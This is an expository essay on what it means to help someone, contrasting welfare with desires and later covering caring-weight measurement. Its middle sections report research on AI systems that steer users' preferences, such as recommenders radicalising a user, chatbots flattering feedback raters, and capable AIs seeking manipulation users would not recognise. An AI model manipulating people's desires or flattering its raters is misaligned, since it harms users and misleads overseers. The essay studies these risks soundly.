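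A helper who controls which people will exist in the future could satisfy either aim too easily. The defender of welfare raises this objection against desires. If all that mattered were how well people could fulfil their desires, the helper could create only people who want grass to be green, and all of them would be fully satisfied. But if all that mattered were happiness, the helper could create people who become ecstatic at the sight of green grass. The defender can avoid this problem by counting agency as part of welfare, so that a life of passive ecstasy is not the best life. That is a reasonable view of welfare, but the two aims are then no longer cleanly separate, because concern for welfare includes some concern for agency.

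Another reply rejects the loophole itself. It holds that agency means making choices and changing the world to suit one's own values, and that someone who only wants grass to be green hardly does either, so maximising agency would not produce such people. The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it shows that agency and the satisfaction of desires are different goals. It also leaves open what a helper may build. An AI system designed to want nothing except to play noughts and crosses might play all day and make real choices at every move. Its designer would not have overridden anyone's wishes, because the system had none before it was built. Humans did not choose the hunger and sex drive that evolution gave them either.

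One way to settle these cases is to care about the welfare of everyone who exists or might exist, and about any agency that those who already exist have. A helper with this view would be most concerned not to take away people's agency, and would have no reason to create new agents just so that they could get what they want. This seems to fit common judgments better than either aim alone, but the helper would still need a way to weigh welfare against agency when Anna asks for the piano.

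### What to give a paperclip maximizer

Anna's desires and her welfare overlap a good deal, so it is hard to tell from her case whether kindness needs the idea of welfare. A thought experiment from AI safety separates the two. A *paperclip maximizer* is an AI system whose only desire is for the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. Suppose someone kind has a warehouse of spare steel and wants to help the maximizer.

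A helper can know that a machine wants only to make paperclips, but it is much harder to say what would be good for the machine. It would exchange any amount of pleasure, friendship or long life for one more paperclip. It values its own survival only because it expects to make more paperclips, and it would agree to be melted down if that yielded more. In that case, a helper could satisfy the machine's desires completely by destroying it. Neither the machine nor someone bargaining with it needs an idea of the machine's self-interest. So a helper can, in a recognisable sense, serve another agent's desires without any notion of that agent's welfare.

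Darwall would probably call this respect rather than benevolence. He argues that a morality that gives equal weight to everyone's preferences makes more sense when based on equal respect than on equal concern, though people have usually presented it as a form of benevolence. His theory also allows the reverse of the paperclip maximizer. If someone can sensibly care about a plant species for its own sake, then things can be good or bad for the species even though it wants nothing. Readers who find that odd may suspect that his notion of welfare is too detached from anyone's point of view.

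Even a helper who aims only to satisfy desires has to decide whose desires count. Most people would feel much more for a conscious paperclip maximizer that hopes for more paperclips than for factory software that makes paperclips but experiences nothing. Yet the software may also have desires, in the thin sense that attributing them to it helps predict what it does. A thermostat has desires in that sense too. A helper who leaves out the thermostat seems to be asking whether there is anyone there for whom things can go well or badly. Strictly, this question is about consciousness and not yet about welfare, but a helper who asks it is considering something besides desire.

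The decision gets harder when desires conflict. Suppose a thousand sadists on distant planets each want a particular stranger to be tortured, and will never learn whether it happened. Give each sadist's desire a strength of 1 and the victim's desire to avoid torture a strength of 500. A helper that added up desires would arrange the torture, because 1,000 outweighs 500. It could refuse to count sadistic desires, but nothing in the idea of satisfying desires justifies leaving them out. The obvious justification is a judgment about welfare: torture is terrible for the victim, whereas the sadists lose nothing they will notice. The same judgment would lead most helpers to spend scarce steel on a hospital rather than on paperclips, however many distant machines wanted paperclips.

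The method also works poorly for agents who do not yet exist. A helper could take the steel needed to build a paperclip maximizer and make paperclips from it instead. If the helper could make more paperclips than the machine would, building the machine would go against the machine's own desires. And since a possible agent could want almost anything, a helper who tried to satisfy all possible agents would not know what to do first.

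A helper that aims at the recipient's welfare avoids these results but has to rely on its own notion of welfare. Suppose a friend asks you to give to a malaria charity instead of taking her on a cruise for her birthday. You book the cruise anyway because you believe it would do her more good. She would have good reason to be annoyed, even though you acted for her sake. If there are objective facts about what is good for people, you might at least be right that the cruise is better for her. If there are none, and "good for her" only expresses what you favour for people like her, you have put your own wishes ahead of hers.

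A partial remedy is to give people only things they want, though not always what they want most. An aunt might buy her nephew a microscope, which he will enjoy, although he would have preferred a bicycle. She used her own values to choose which of his wishes to meet. This seems acceptable for presents between relatives, since he has no claim on her money. It would be a poor standard for Maria or anyone else Anna relies on to do what she asks.

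### If welfare is getting what one wants

All these conflicts assume that a person's welfare can differ from the satisfaction of her desires. According to the *desire theory of welfare*, it cannot, because her welfare consists entirely in getting what she wants. A desire theorist will not accept the earlier reply that what a person wants is only what is good according to her, so we can grant the theory and ask what remains of the difference between Tom and Maria.

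They still disagree about whose judgement governs. Tom moved the piano when he copied Anna's scores for her desires into his own column for her welfare, but that assumed he took her scores as given. Suppose she wants above all to stay in her own home, and would score that at 80, compared with 9 for the piano. Tom thinks the rails would cut her risk of a fall that puts her in a care home from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. On her own scale the rails are then worth 0.15 × 80 = 12, so he fits them and tells her that he is only giving her what she wants. Anna knows how she moves about her bathroom, and thinks the rails would cut the risk from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. By her estimate they are worth 0.05 × 80 = 4, so she would still prefer that he moved the piano.

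Tom and Maria both accept the desire theory, and both are guided by Anna's desires. Tom acts on his own estimate of what will satisfy them, while Maria treats Anna's decision as final. Tom would also defer to Anna if he thought she judged the risks better than he did, but he would stop once he was confident she was wrong. The spouse with the blazer is in the same position as Tom. So if the desire theory is true, it settles what is ultimately good for Anna, but it doesn't make her any less exposed to a helper who trusts his own calculations over hers.

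The theory also has to say which desires count. Suppose Anna wants her savings to pay for her granddaughter's education, even if she has to live in a cold house. If all her desires count, paying for the education makes her better off despite the cold, provided that the education matters enough to her. Self-sacrifice of the kind Darwall describes then becomes impossible, because giving something up for what one values most always benefits oneself. The theory also runs into a paradox when someone's strongest desire is for his own life to go badly, because a bad life would satisfy that desire and so count as a good one.

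Counting only desires that concern the person's own life would not remove that paradox, but it would make self-sacrifice possible again. Anna's wish to be warm would still count toward her welfare, but her wish for her granddaughter would not. The two helpers would then have different aims again, since Tom turns up the heating for the sake of Anna's welfare and Maria pays the school fees because that is what Anna wants most. So a desire theory can make the two aims the same only if it is broad enough to give an odd account of self-sacrifice.

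*Beneficence, Interests, and Wellbeing in Medicine* describes the word "benefit" as ambiguous between what a patient wishes and objective criteria of wellbeing. It proposes a conception that combines the patient's health and functioning with her own view of her good. This seems closer to how people think about welfare than either part alone, but someone has to weigh the two parts against each other. If the doctor does it, and the patient cares more about finishing a piece of work than about living longer, the doctor may give her view less weight than she would.

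Restricting the theory to idealized desires would help with the case of Anna's risk of falling if she had the facts wrong. It would help less with the depressed man, who already knows that he would enjoy the evening. If a friend talked him into coming out, he might be glad once he was there, and she would then have satisfied a desire that he did not have when she arrived.

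## Which desires count when desires can change?

A helper can also satisfy Anna by changing what she wants. Suppose her friend Greg spends the weekend at her hospital bedside and talks her out of wanting the piano. He reminds her how seldom she played it and how much lighter the front room looked without it. By Sunday evening she wants the room to stay clear, and she is delighted to find it that way when she comes home a few days later.

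This gives the helper a fourth option, *persuade*. It takes up as much of the weekend as either job, so the helper keeps 6 units. Anna enjoys the company, which does her some good. The piano stays in the garage, so the weekend barely satisfies the desires she had on Friday but fully satisfies the desires she has on Sunday. The table is based on the assumption that the other three options don't change her desires.

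| Option | Helper's own gain | Recipient's welfare, as the helper judges it | Satisfaction of her prior desires | Satisfaction of the desires she ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Improve | 6 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| As asked | 6 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Persuade | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

A helper that maximizes the satisfaction of the desires Anna ends up with will persuade her, because that scores 10 rather than 9. A helper that goes by her prior desires will do as she asked, because that scores 9 rather than 1. Tom, who goes by his own view of her welfare, would rather fit the rails than persuade her, because 6 + 8w is greater than 6 + 3w for any caring weight w above zero. So persuasion mainly appeals to helpers who aim to satisfy her desires, and only under some rules about which desires count.

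### A model of desires that can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model of this problem. The model starts from the *Markov decision process*, a standard description of a helper that acts step by step. At each step, the helper takes an action a in state s, and the world moves to a new state s′. A *reward function* R(s, a, s′) scores the step, and the helper looks for the *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. The reward function represents what the recipient wants, and in the standard process it never changes.

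Carroll and colleagues' new model lets the score change by adding a variable θ for the recipient's *cognitive state*, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates a step, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The score becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same delivery can be worth 9 to Anna on Friday and 0 on Sunday. The helper's action affects both the next state of the world and the next θ. A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to every θ that the recipient could reach.

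In this model, a helper *influences* the recipient if her desires develop differently than they would have if the helper had done nothing. A rule creates an *incentive* for influence if every policy that is best under the rule influences the recipient. Neither definition depends on intention. If Maria brings back the piano and Anna takes up lessons again, that also counts as influence.

In the simplest example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates each step in which the system does nothing at 10 and each step in which it shows him conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them once turns him into a believer, who rates each further showing at 100 and each step without one at −100. The original Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to like them, while the believer wants it always to show them, even if he stops believing.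 No course of action is best by both sets of ratings.

### Prior desires

The simplest way to guard against Greg is to score everything by the desires Anna had before he arrived. Greg then scores 1 for persuading her, however pleased she becomes. Bob is safe too, because his later enthusiasm does not count.

The same rule also preserves mistakes. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns what he wants, its best policy is to keep feeding him those theories and to draw him back in if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages those patterns after he would otherwise have begun to question them. Asking a user again every few months what he wants might not help, because he may repeat his old wishes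 if the system has kept him from changing.

Tying a helper to someone's prior desires does not even guarantee that it will leave that person as they are. In one example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it until his AI assistant motivates him. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it. If the assistant follows his original desires, it should keep pushing him to be a poet for the rest of his life.

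Carroll and colleagues adapted the Derek example from a case that the philosopher Derek Parfit used to ask whether past desires give anyone a reason to act. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit separated desires that are conditional on their own persistence from desires that are not. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if he still feels like swimming then. A young man who wants above all to be a poet may attach no such condition. If he loses all interest in poetry as he gets older, few people would say that he still has a reason to write poems, however strongly he once wanted to. Some people hold that a person's future desires give him reasons now because it makes no difference when he has them. Parfit thought the poet's case was awkward for this view, since it implies that past desires should count as well.

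Anna's request probably depends on her still wanting the piano when it arrives. If she rang on Wednesday to say she no longer wanted it, Maria would be foolish to deliver it because Anna had wanted it last Friday. But then Greg did not frustrate Anna's prior desire by talking her out of it, because that desire depended on her continuing to want the piano. To forbid what Greg did, the rule that a helper should follow prior desires must treat a desire that someone was talked out of differently from one that faded by itself. That requires some account of which influences are acceptable, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

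Some requests are plainly unconditional. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as remarkably happy. Dworkin imagined that years earlier, when she was competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she became demented, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. She meant the request to apply when she no longer held it, so her present contentment does not cancel it the way Anna's phone call would.

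Dworkin argued that giving Margo the antibiotics would violate her autonomy. He distinguished *experiential interests*, such as enjoying music or a sandwich, from *critical interests*, which concern what a person thinks would make her life as a whole a success. Margo still has experiential interests, but he thought she could no longer form convictions about her critical interests, so the convictions in her document still applied. He accepted that carers might have other good reasons to treat her.

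The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that carers should attend to the patient in front of them. People who sign such documents often know little about life with dementia, and they cannot revise their instructions once they experience it. Many people also don't live by an overall plan of the sort Dworkin had in mind. And if the disease has destroyed enough of Margo's memory and personality, it is doubtful whether the woman who signed had the right to decide for the woman who now has pneumonia.

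Dresser has the stronger argument when the patient is contented and the document rests on a guess about what dementia would feel like. The main argument for prior desires also doesn't apply to Margo. Counting Anna's prior desires protects her because Greg could otherwise benefit from changing her mind, but no helper made Margo content. The case for withholding the antibiotics therefore rests on her autonomy alone, and she can't now be asked how much of her own happiness she meant to give up for it.

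### Current and final desires

In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard those instructions and order fast food. A helper that follows current desires places the order, which respects Alice as she is now.

A helper that plans ahead under the same rule must consider what Anna will want next month, and it may be able to choose what that is. Suppose the piano would satisfy her desires at 9 units a week for as long as she wants it. Greg's persuasion would give her 1 unit in the first week, while she is still wavering, and 10 in every week after that. Over n weeks the piano gives 9n and persuasion gives 10n − 9, so the two are equal at nine weeks and persuasion is ahead from the tenth. For Bob, the option that changes his desires pulls ahead sooner. Over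 two steps, doing nothing scores 20 and showing him conspiracy theories scores 0, but over three steps doing nothing scores 30 and showing him the theories scores 100.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases where the recipient has two possible sets of desires and can't return to the first after changing to the second. If the recipient's long-run average satisfaction can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a helper that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. They think many recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see online, have a similar objective, because they count each click according to what the user wants at that moment.

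A helper that looked only at the coming week would bring back the piano. But short-sightedness creates its own incentives. A recommender that looks only one step ahead will serve clickbait, because it gets more clicks now and the recommender doesn't account for the user's later disappointment with the site. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

One reason to count only *final* desires is that people often judge an experience more wisely when they look back on it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul have proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off afterwards by her own judgment. But the helper may have produced that judgment. If only final desires count, Greg persuades Anna straight away, and the AI system turns Bob into a believer even if it can act for only one step.

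Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to how companies train chatbots on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers after reading them. A model can do well in these comparisons by being right, but also by flattering the reader, sounding authoritative or leaving out inconvenient information. The resemblance is looser than their formula suggests, because flattery may lead a rater to misjudge whether an answer gives her what she wants without changing what she wants.

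### What she would have wanted

Another approach uses desires that Anna does not actually have, such as her idealized desires. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something similar for humanity as a whole. He called it *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were.

This rule lets a helper correct errors that following prior desires would leave in place. For example, the helper can fit the rails because an hour with a physiotherapist would have persuaded Anna to accept them. The rule also blocks Greg if his arguments would no longer convince her after a night's sleep. But nobody can observe what she would want in ideal conditions, and families often misjudge even patients' actual wishes. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a machine could infer these ideal desires from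 her behaviour, because it would have to know which of her choices were mistakes. They cite results showing that no method can learn a person's biases in general.

Someone also has to decide what counts as better information. An hour with her old piano teacher might lead Anna to score the piano at 12, without the teacher telling her anything false. If the order of the two visits affected what she ended up wanting, the helper imagining them would be choosing her idealized desires for her. A helper who was confident that he knew what her idealized desires were could override what she actually wants as freely as Tom does.

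The remaining candidate is what Anna would have wanted without the helper. Unlike using her prior desires, this allows her to change her mind, but the helper gets no credit for changing it. If the hospital has already booked the physiotherapist for Monday, the helper should use the scores Anna will have after the appointment. If there is no appointment, it should use her current scores. The idealized rule would favour the rails in either case.

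Carroll and colleagues point out that a person's desires can also change for the worse without the helper's influence. If a salesman is about to talk Anna into an expensive stairlift she doesn't need, a helper following this rule should help her buy it. Anna would never have discovered the cello without a teacher, so the teacher also gets no credit under this rule for the pleasure she comes to take in it.

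The baseline is also hard to define. Researchers studying the effects of social media feeds have compared them with chronological feeds, random recommendations and no platform at all, and the measured influence of a feed differs depending on the baseline. Tom has known Anna for decades, so it hardly makes sense to ask what she would want if he had never been her friend. The comparison would have to be with what she would want if he did nothing this weekend.

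### How the rules compare

Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria. Five correspond to the rules above. Two modify the rule of current desires, one by forbidding any influence on the recipient's desires and the other by having the helper look only one step ahead. The last, *ParetoUD*, requires that every version of the recipient who could come about judge the helper's policy at least as good as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the helper picks one to which no alternative is better for some versions without being worse for others.

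The table shows what a helper should do under seven of the criteria. In the last column, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch, to exercise. She doesn't want nudges now, but she would after exercising. The table omits idealized desires because the answer depends on which version of each person someone picks as the ideal.

| Desires that count | Bob | Derek | Clickbait | Diana |
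|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | Do nothing | Push him to write | Clickbait | Do nothing |
| Current | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing | News, then clickbait at the last step | Nudge |
| Final | Show conspiracy theories | Push him until the last step | News | Nudge |
| What they would have been without the helper | Do nothing | Push him to write | Clickbait | Do nothing |
| Current, with no influence allowed | Do nothing | Do nothing | News | Do nothing |
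| Current, one step ahead | Do nothing | Push him to write | Clickbait | Do nothing |
| Those of every possible version (ParetoUD) | Do nothing | Do nothing | News | Do nothing |

Only two rules in the table avoid every result that Carroll and colleagues mark as undesirable, and both do so by having the helper behave as if it were not there. (The site would show news by default.) Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that both rules may be too cautious to be useful, since a tutor or therapist who never influenced anyone would be pointless.

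ParetoUD is meant to guard against manipulation, but it could also forbid what Anna asked for and allow Greg to talk her out of it. Suppose that, once persuaded, Anna would give 0 to the piano, 9 to the rails, 10 to Greg's visit and 8 to a weekend in which the helper stayed at home, since the room stayed clear. Bringing back the piano then fails the test, because the persuaded Anna would rather the helper had done nothing, and she gets a veto even if nobody ever persuades her. Greg's visit passes because the original Anna gives it 1 against 0 for doing nothing, and the persuaded Anna gives it 10 against 8.

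Bob's and Diana's cases have the same scores. Each at first gives inaction 10 and the influence −100, but after being influenced would give inaction −100 and the influence 100. Yet most people would object much more to turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist than to getting Diana off the couch. If they are right, no rule that uses only such scores can give the right answer in both cases. Someone could reply that the scores leave out whatever makes the cases different, such as Bob ending up with false beliefs. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but doubt that anyone could include everything relevant in the scores in practice.

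They conclude that designers will have to choose between helping only where it is unambiguously good, which risks doing very little, and making difficult judgments about which influences are acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. Their examples are simple and use numbers they chose themselves, so they show that each rule can fail but not how often it would.

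When people make these judgments, they also consider how a person feels about having their desires changed. Their model leaves this out because a person's reward function scores what happens but cannot directly score a change from one set of desires to another. Anna may not mind ending up with a clear front room and still mind very much that Greg worked to change what she wanted while she was ill.

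### Counsel and manipulation

Greg might have reminded Anna of true things she had forgotten, or played on her fear of being a burden. The table at the start of this section would be the same either way. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that nobody has found a principled line between counsel and manipulation, and suspects there may not be one. Byrnes, who works on how to give safe motives to future AI systems that resemble the human brain, worries that a system which wanted some outcome and also wanted to follow people's norms would gradually shift the norms until they allowed the outcome.

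Byrnes thinks that people ordinarily draw the line by tracing an action back to someone's will. If a man lies to a woman about what a button does and she presses it, the act seems to come from his will, not hers. Byrnes considers this picture false because it treats the will as having no causes, and expects a helper that understands people very well to stop finding it convincing. To a machine that could predict how Anna would respond to any remark, her wish for the piano and her wish for a clear room would both be products of things that had happened to her. People also choose the word according to whether they like the result, so Greg would probably say that he gave Anna advice.

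One commenter objected that we can define deception, at least, without a theory of free will. A deceiver says false or partly true things that predictably give someone wrong beliefs, and the victim then acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the deceiver. This is a good definition, and it covers the man with the button, but it doesn't cover a case where Greg tells Anna only the truth at a well-chosen time.

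Max Harms, another alignment researcher, had earlier proposed a stopgap that penalises the AI for any difference between what the person values and what she would value if the AI did nothing. Byrnes objected that even plain facts change what people want. Harms replied that he meant only what people value for its own sake. His AI could tell him that a shop was closed, which would change his plans, but it should not tell him harrowing stories that made him care more about pigs. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection. The distinction helps with Anna, since news that the garage had flooded would change her plans without changing her love of music. But the proposal also forbids conversations that many people would be grateful for, as Harms admits.

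A gentler version would let the AI inform people as long as it did not steer them towards any particular desire. Byrnes replies that nobody can explain something difficult without caring whether the listener understands it, and that what people believe affects what they want. One commenter suggested that the AI could aim for people to understand the arguments fully without caring what they conclude. This matches what people expect of a good teacher, and seems the most useful reply for judging a human helper. If Greg had made sure that Anna understood the case for the piano as well as the case against it, and would have fetched it on Sunday if she still wanted it, few people would accuse him of manipulation. The suggestion still depends on telling whether someone has failed to understand an argument or has understood it and disagreed.

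Another possible way to distinguish counsel from manipulation is to use idealized desires. On this view, a helper counsels someone if it moves her towards what she would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection, and manipulates her if it moves her away from that. Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering, but wonders whether such reflection would have a definite result, whether it might drive a person mad, and whether anyone would like where it led. He also has no idea how to train a brain-like AI to want this.

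Abram Demski, who studies the theory of agents, prefers to ask whether a change is *legitimate*. People generally trust their future opinions more than their present ones, but they make exceptions for opinions they would form when drunk or after someone had deliberately made them doubt their memory. Many people refuse heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change in their desires as legitimate. Demski grants that what makes a change legitimate is still a big question, but his test at least lets Anna judge the change beforehand, when Greg has not yet influenced her. She could say on Friday that she would trust her view of the piano after a talk with the physiotherapist, but not after two days alone with Greg.

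People can also consent to influence, as they do when they hire a coach or therapist. Another commenter replied that some clients later feel that their therapist manipulated them. On this view, people who consent are predicting that they will be glad of the changes, and they can be wrong.

Another proposal was that persuasion is counsel if it is good for the person persuaded, and manipulation if it is bad for her and good for the persuader. This is close to how people often use the words, but it defines manipulation by the recipient's welfare. A helper that was supposed to pursue Anna's desires without judging what was good for her would therefore have to judge it to know which of her desires to pursue.

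The researcher John Wentworth offered a more abstract reason to think that a principled line exists. A mind that solves problems by breaking them into smaller ones needs the parts working on the smaller problems not to hijack one another. If a part trying to dry a sweater could take over the part trying to look smart for the evening, the mind would get little done. Wentworth argued that any powerful general intelligence must have some way for its parts to cooperate without manipulating each other, and that the same solution might apply between an AI and a person. Byrnes replied that human minds do not divide into parts so neatly, and that people keep the larger goal in mind while working on the smaller one. Wentworth answered that people often lose sight of it. He acknowledges that his argument does not identify the solution, so it offers little help to anyone judging Greg.

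Several commenters thought people could manage without an exact definition of manipulation. A user could tell an AI not to influence her in ways she would consider manipulation, and to warn her about doubtful cases. This would prevent a lot of manipulation if the AI was honest and wanted to follow the instruction. The main objection was that a very capable AI with some other goal could look for forms of influence that she would not recognise as manipulation at the time, but would have objected to if someone had described them to her beforehand.

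Another commenter described, with low confidence, a proposal from the research group ARC Theory that tries to meet this objection. The AI considers the future versions of the person that each of its possible actions would produce, and acts only in ways that those versions approve of on the whole. Of Anna's four options, three leave her as she was and one produces the persuaded Anna. Averaged over these four, the piano scores (9 + 9 + 9 + 0)/4 = 6.75 and persuasion scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 10)/4 = 3.25, so the helper brings back the piano. But if the helper can think of twenty different ways to talk her out of wanting the piano, twenty of the 23 future Annas want a clear room, and persuasion averages about 8.8 while the piano averages about 1.2. The commenter acknowledges that the proposal needs a reasonable way to weight the possible actions. Whoever sets those weights decides how much to count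 the versions of Anna that the helper could create by persuading her.

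## How to measure how much a helper cares

Greg, Tom and Maria could each claim to care about Anna, and the caring weight w puts a number on such a claim. The formula U = g + w × b covers one helper and one recipient, but most choices affect more people than that. Kaarel Hänni gives the general version in *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications*:

u_i = Σ_j w_ij x_j

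Here i is the helper, and j is each person whose experiences matter, including the helper. The welfare of person j is x_j, the helper's caring weight on that person is w_ij, and Σ means adding up the products w_ij x_j for everyone. The helper tries to maximize the total, u_i, or its average value when the outcome is uncertain. Two people can put different weights on each other, so Tom's weight on Anna could be 0.7 while hers on him is 0.3.

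An observer who considers only Tom and Anna can misjudge how much Tom cares about Anna, because he may also be weighing other people's welfare. Suppose Tom's daughter wants to go camping with him and would lose 3 units if he went to Anna's. If his weight on his daughter is 0.8, he counts her loss as 2.4. He would also lose 4 units of his own welfare by fitting the rails, so he goes to Anna's only if 8w is more than 6.4, which means a weight on Anna above 0.8. If his weight on Anna is 0.7, he goes camping, and a neighbour who doesn't know about the daughter wrongly concludes that it is below 0.5.

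### What a single choice reveals

If the choice affects nobody else, a helper who must give up c units to bring the recipient b units will help when w × b is greater than c. The threshold for w is therefore c/b, which for Tom and the rails was 4/8, or 0.5.

Suppose instead that the hospital will fit the rails for free if someone rings to book, and Tom loses only 0.1 of a unit by calling. The benefit to Anna is still 8, so the threshold falls to 0.1/8 = 0.0125. The helper with a weight of 0.1, who stayed at home before, now makes the call.

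We therefore learn little about how much a helper cares when he agrees to something that takes little effort. If Tom rings the hospital, his weight is above 0.0125, which is probably true of everyone in Anna's address book. If he won't ring, we learn much more, because his weight must be below 0.0125. When the help is demanding, we learn more from agreement than from refusal. If Tom makes the call but would not give up his weekend, his weight is between 0.0125 and 0.5, and the top of that range is forty times the bottom. To narrow it, we would have to see whether he helps when the threshold is between those values.

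### Welfare trade-off ratios

Psychologists deliberately create such choices. They call the caring weight the *welfare trade-off ratio*. Qi, Vul and Powell (2025), in *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios*, define it with the same formula and write the weight as λ. They allow λ to be negative, for someone who would accept a loss to make another person worse off, whereas Hänni assumes that no weight is below zero.

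In the simplest test, Alice chooses between $5 for herself and $10 for Bob. If a dollar does each of them the same amount of good, she gives Bob the money when 10λ is greater than 5, so her choice shows only whether λ is above or below 0.5. If λ could be anywhere from −2 to 3, a researcher would need 9 such choices to get within 0.5 of the right value and 49 to get within 0.1.

Qi and colleagues reduce this to one response by having Alice give up more for each further unit of help. She moves a slider, and at position x she gets 70 − 11.25x² and Bob gets 50 + 22.5x. Moving from 0 to 0.5 takes 2.8 from her and gives him 11.25. Moving from 0.5 to 1 gives him another 11.25 but takes 8.4 from her. At any position x, she gives up x units for the next unit Bob gets, so she should stop where x equals λ. If λ is 0.5, her total (her payoff plus λ times his) is 95 at x = 0, about 97.8 at x = 0.5, and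 95 again at x = 1. Qi and colleagues report from three experiments that a single response is highly reliable and predicts an altruistic decision with real consequences.

Most studies still use a series of choices. In *Consistent Kindness*, Curry, San Miguel and colleagues (2026) asked 6,601 Americans to name a relative, a friend and a colleague and to imagine a typical stranger. Participants made 15 choices for each of these people, with thresholds from 0.10 to 1.50. For example, the choice between $11.77 for themselves and $13.07 for the other person has a threshold of 0.90.

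People's answers rarely fit one weight exactly, so Curry and colleagues looked for the weight that fitted the most answers. Suppose the thresholds rise in steps of 0.1, and Tom gives Anna the money at every threshold up to 0.6, keeps it at 0.7, gives it at 0.8 and keeps it from then on. Weights of 0.65 and 0.85 each fit 14 of his 15 answers. When two weights fit equally well, the estimate is their geometric mean (the square root of their product), here about 0.74.

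The best-fitting weight matched 91 to 93 per cent of people's choices on average. Even with random answers, it would have matched 68 per cent, because the method picks whichever weight fits the answers best. *Cognitive foundations for helping and harming others* (2023) reports similar consistency in both industrialised and small-scale societies. This consistency is good evidence that people use something like a ratio to make these choices. In Curry and colleagues' study, a ratio also fitted the money choices better than a rule based only on the giver's cost or only on the recipient's benefit.

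The average ratios were 1.08 for relatives, 0.94 for friends, 0.86 for colleagues and 0.73 for strangers. These ratios are high, and the choices were hypothetical. Curry and colleagues cite an earlier online study that found a median of 0.27 for strangers, and a study of American students that found ratios of 0.26 for strangers in low need and 0.60 for strangers in high need. The students may have cared equally about both groups of strangers. The same weight on a stranger's welfare would produce both ratios if a dollar did a stranger in high need 2.3 times as much good as a dollar did a stranger in low need.

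Curry and colleagues also asked about acts such as carrying someone's heavy bags. Other people had rated this act at 1.99 for cost and 7.77 for benefit, on scales from 1 to 9, which gives it a threshold of 0.26. The weights estimated from such acts correlated only modestly with those from money, between 0.26 for relatives and 0.37 for strangers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures agreed perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. One reason for the modest correlations is that the acts were too easy. No act for relatives had a threshold above 0.69, and about half of the participants scored at the top of the scale. Most people will carry their mother's bags, so a researcher learns as little about them from this act as we learn about Tom from his phone call to the hospital.

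### The social value orientation slider

Some people are more generous than others, even towards strangers. Psychologists call this general tendency *social value orientation*. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced the usual test, the slider measure. A person divides points between herself and an anonymous stranger six times, each time choosing any position on a line between two endpoints.

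The table shows the six lines, with the chooser's points first and the stranger's second. The next column gives the caring weight at which someone who follows the weighted sum would switch from one end of the line to the other. The last column shows what that person would choose at a weight of 0.5.

| Line | One end | Other end | Switch at a weight of | Choice at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 85 | 85, 15 | 0 | 85, 85 |
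| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | −0.43 | 100, 50 |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 | 2.33 | 85, 85 |
| 4 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 | 0.41 | 50, 100 |
| 5 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 1 | 100, 50 |
| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | 0.43 | 85, 85 |

To score the test, Murphy and colleagues average the points she keeps and the points she gives, subtract 50 from each, and take the arctangent of the second result divided by the first. At a weight of 0.5, she keeps 84.2 points on average and gives 75.8. Subtracting 50 leaves 34.2 and 25.8, so the angle is arctan(25.8/34.2), or about 37 degrees. They class angles above about 57 degrees as altruistic, those from about 22 to 57 as prosocial, those from −12 to 22 as individualistic, and those below −12 as competitive.

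The calculation gives the same result for any weight between 0.43 and 1, because no line has a switching point in that range. Qi and colleagues criticise the measure for this reason. The gap at lower weights matters more for judging a helper who cares a little. Every weight above 0 and below 0.41 gives an angle of 7.82 degrees, which Murphy and colleagues describe as perfectly individualistic. It was the most common score in their data. Some people with that score may have had no concern for the stranger, while others may have valued the stranger's welfare a third as much as their own.

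An angle of 37 degrees is also ambiguous, because a person who only dislikes unequal outcomes scores 37.48 and the weighted sum has no term for equality. Murphy and colleagues added nine further lines to separate wanting equality from wanting the largest joint total. Among 79 consistently prosocial people, 54 per cent were closer to the first motive and 45 per cent to the second.

The scores are fairly stable over time. When 46 people took the test twice, a week apart, their angles correlated at 0.915. In *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure*, Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025) followed American online workers, starting with 1,009 people in 2015. People's rank order correlated at 0.64 after two years and 0.58 after four. The two-year correlations were lower for simpler games. The correlation was 0.45 for the *dictator game*, in which one person splits a sum with a stranger who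 has no say. It was 0.33 for the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

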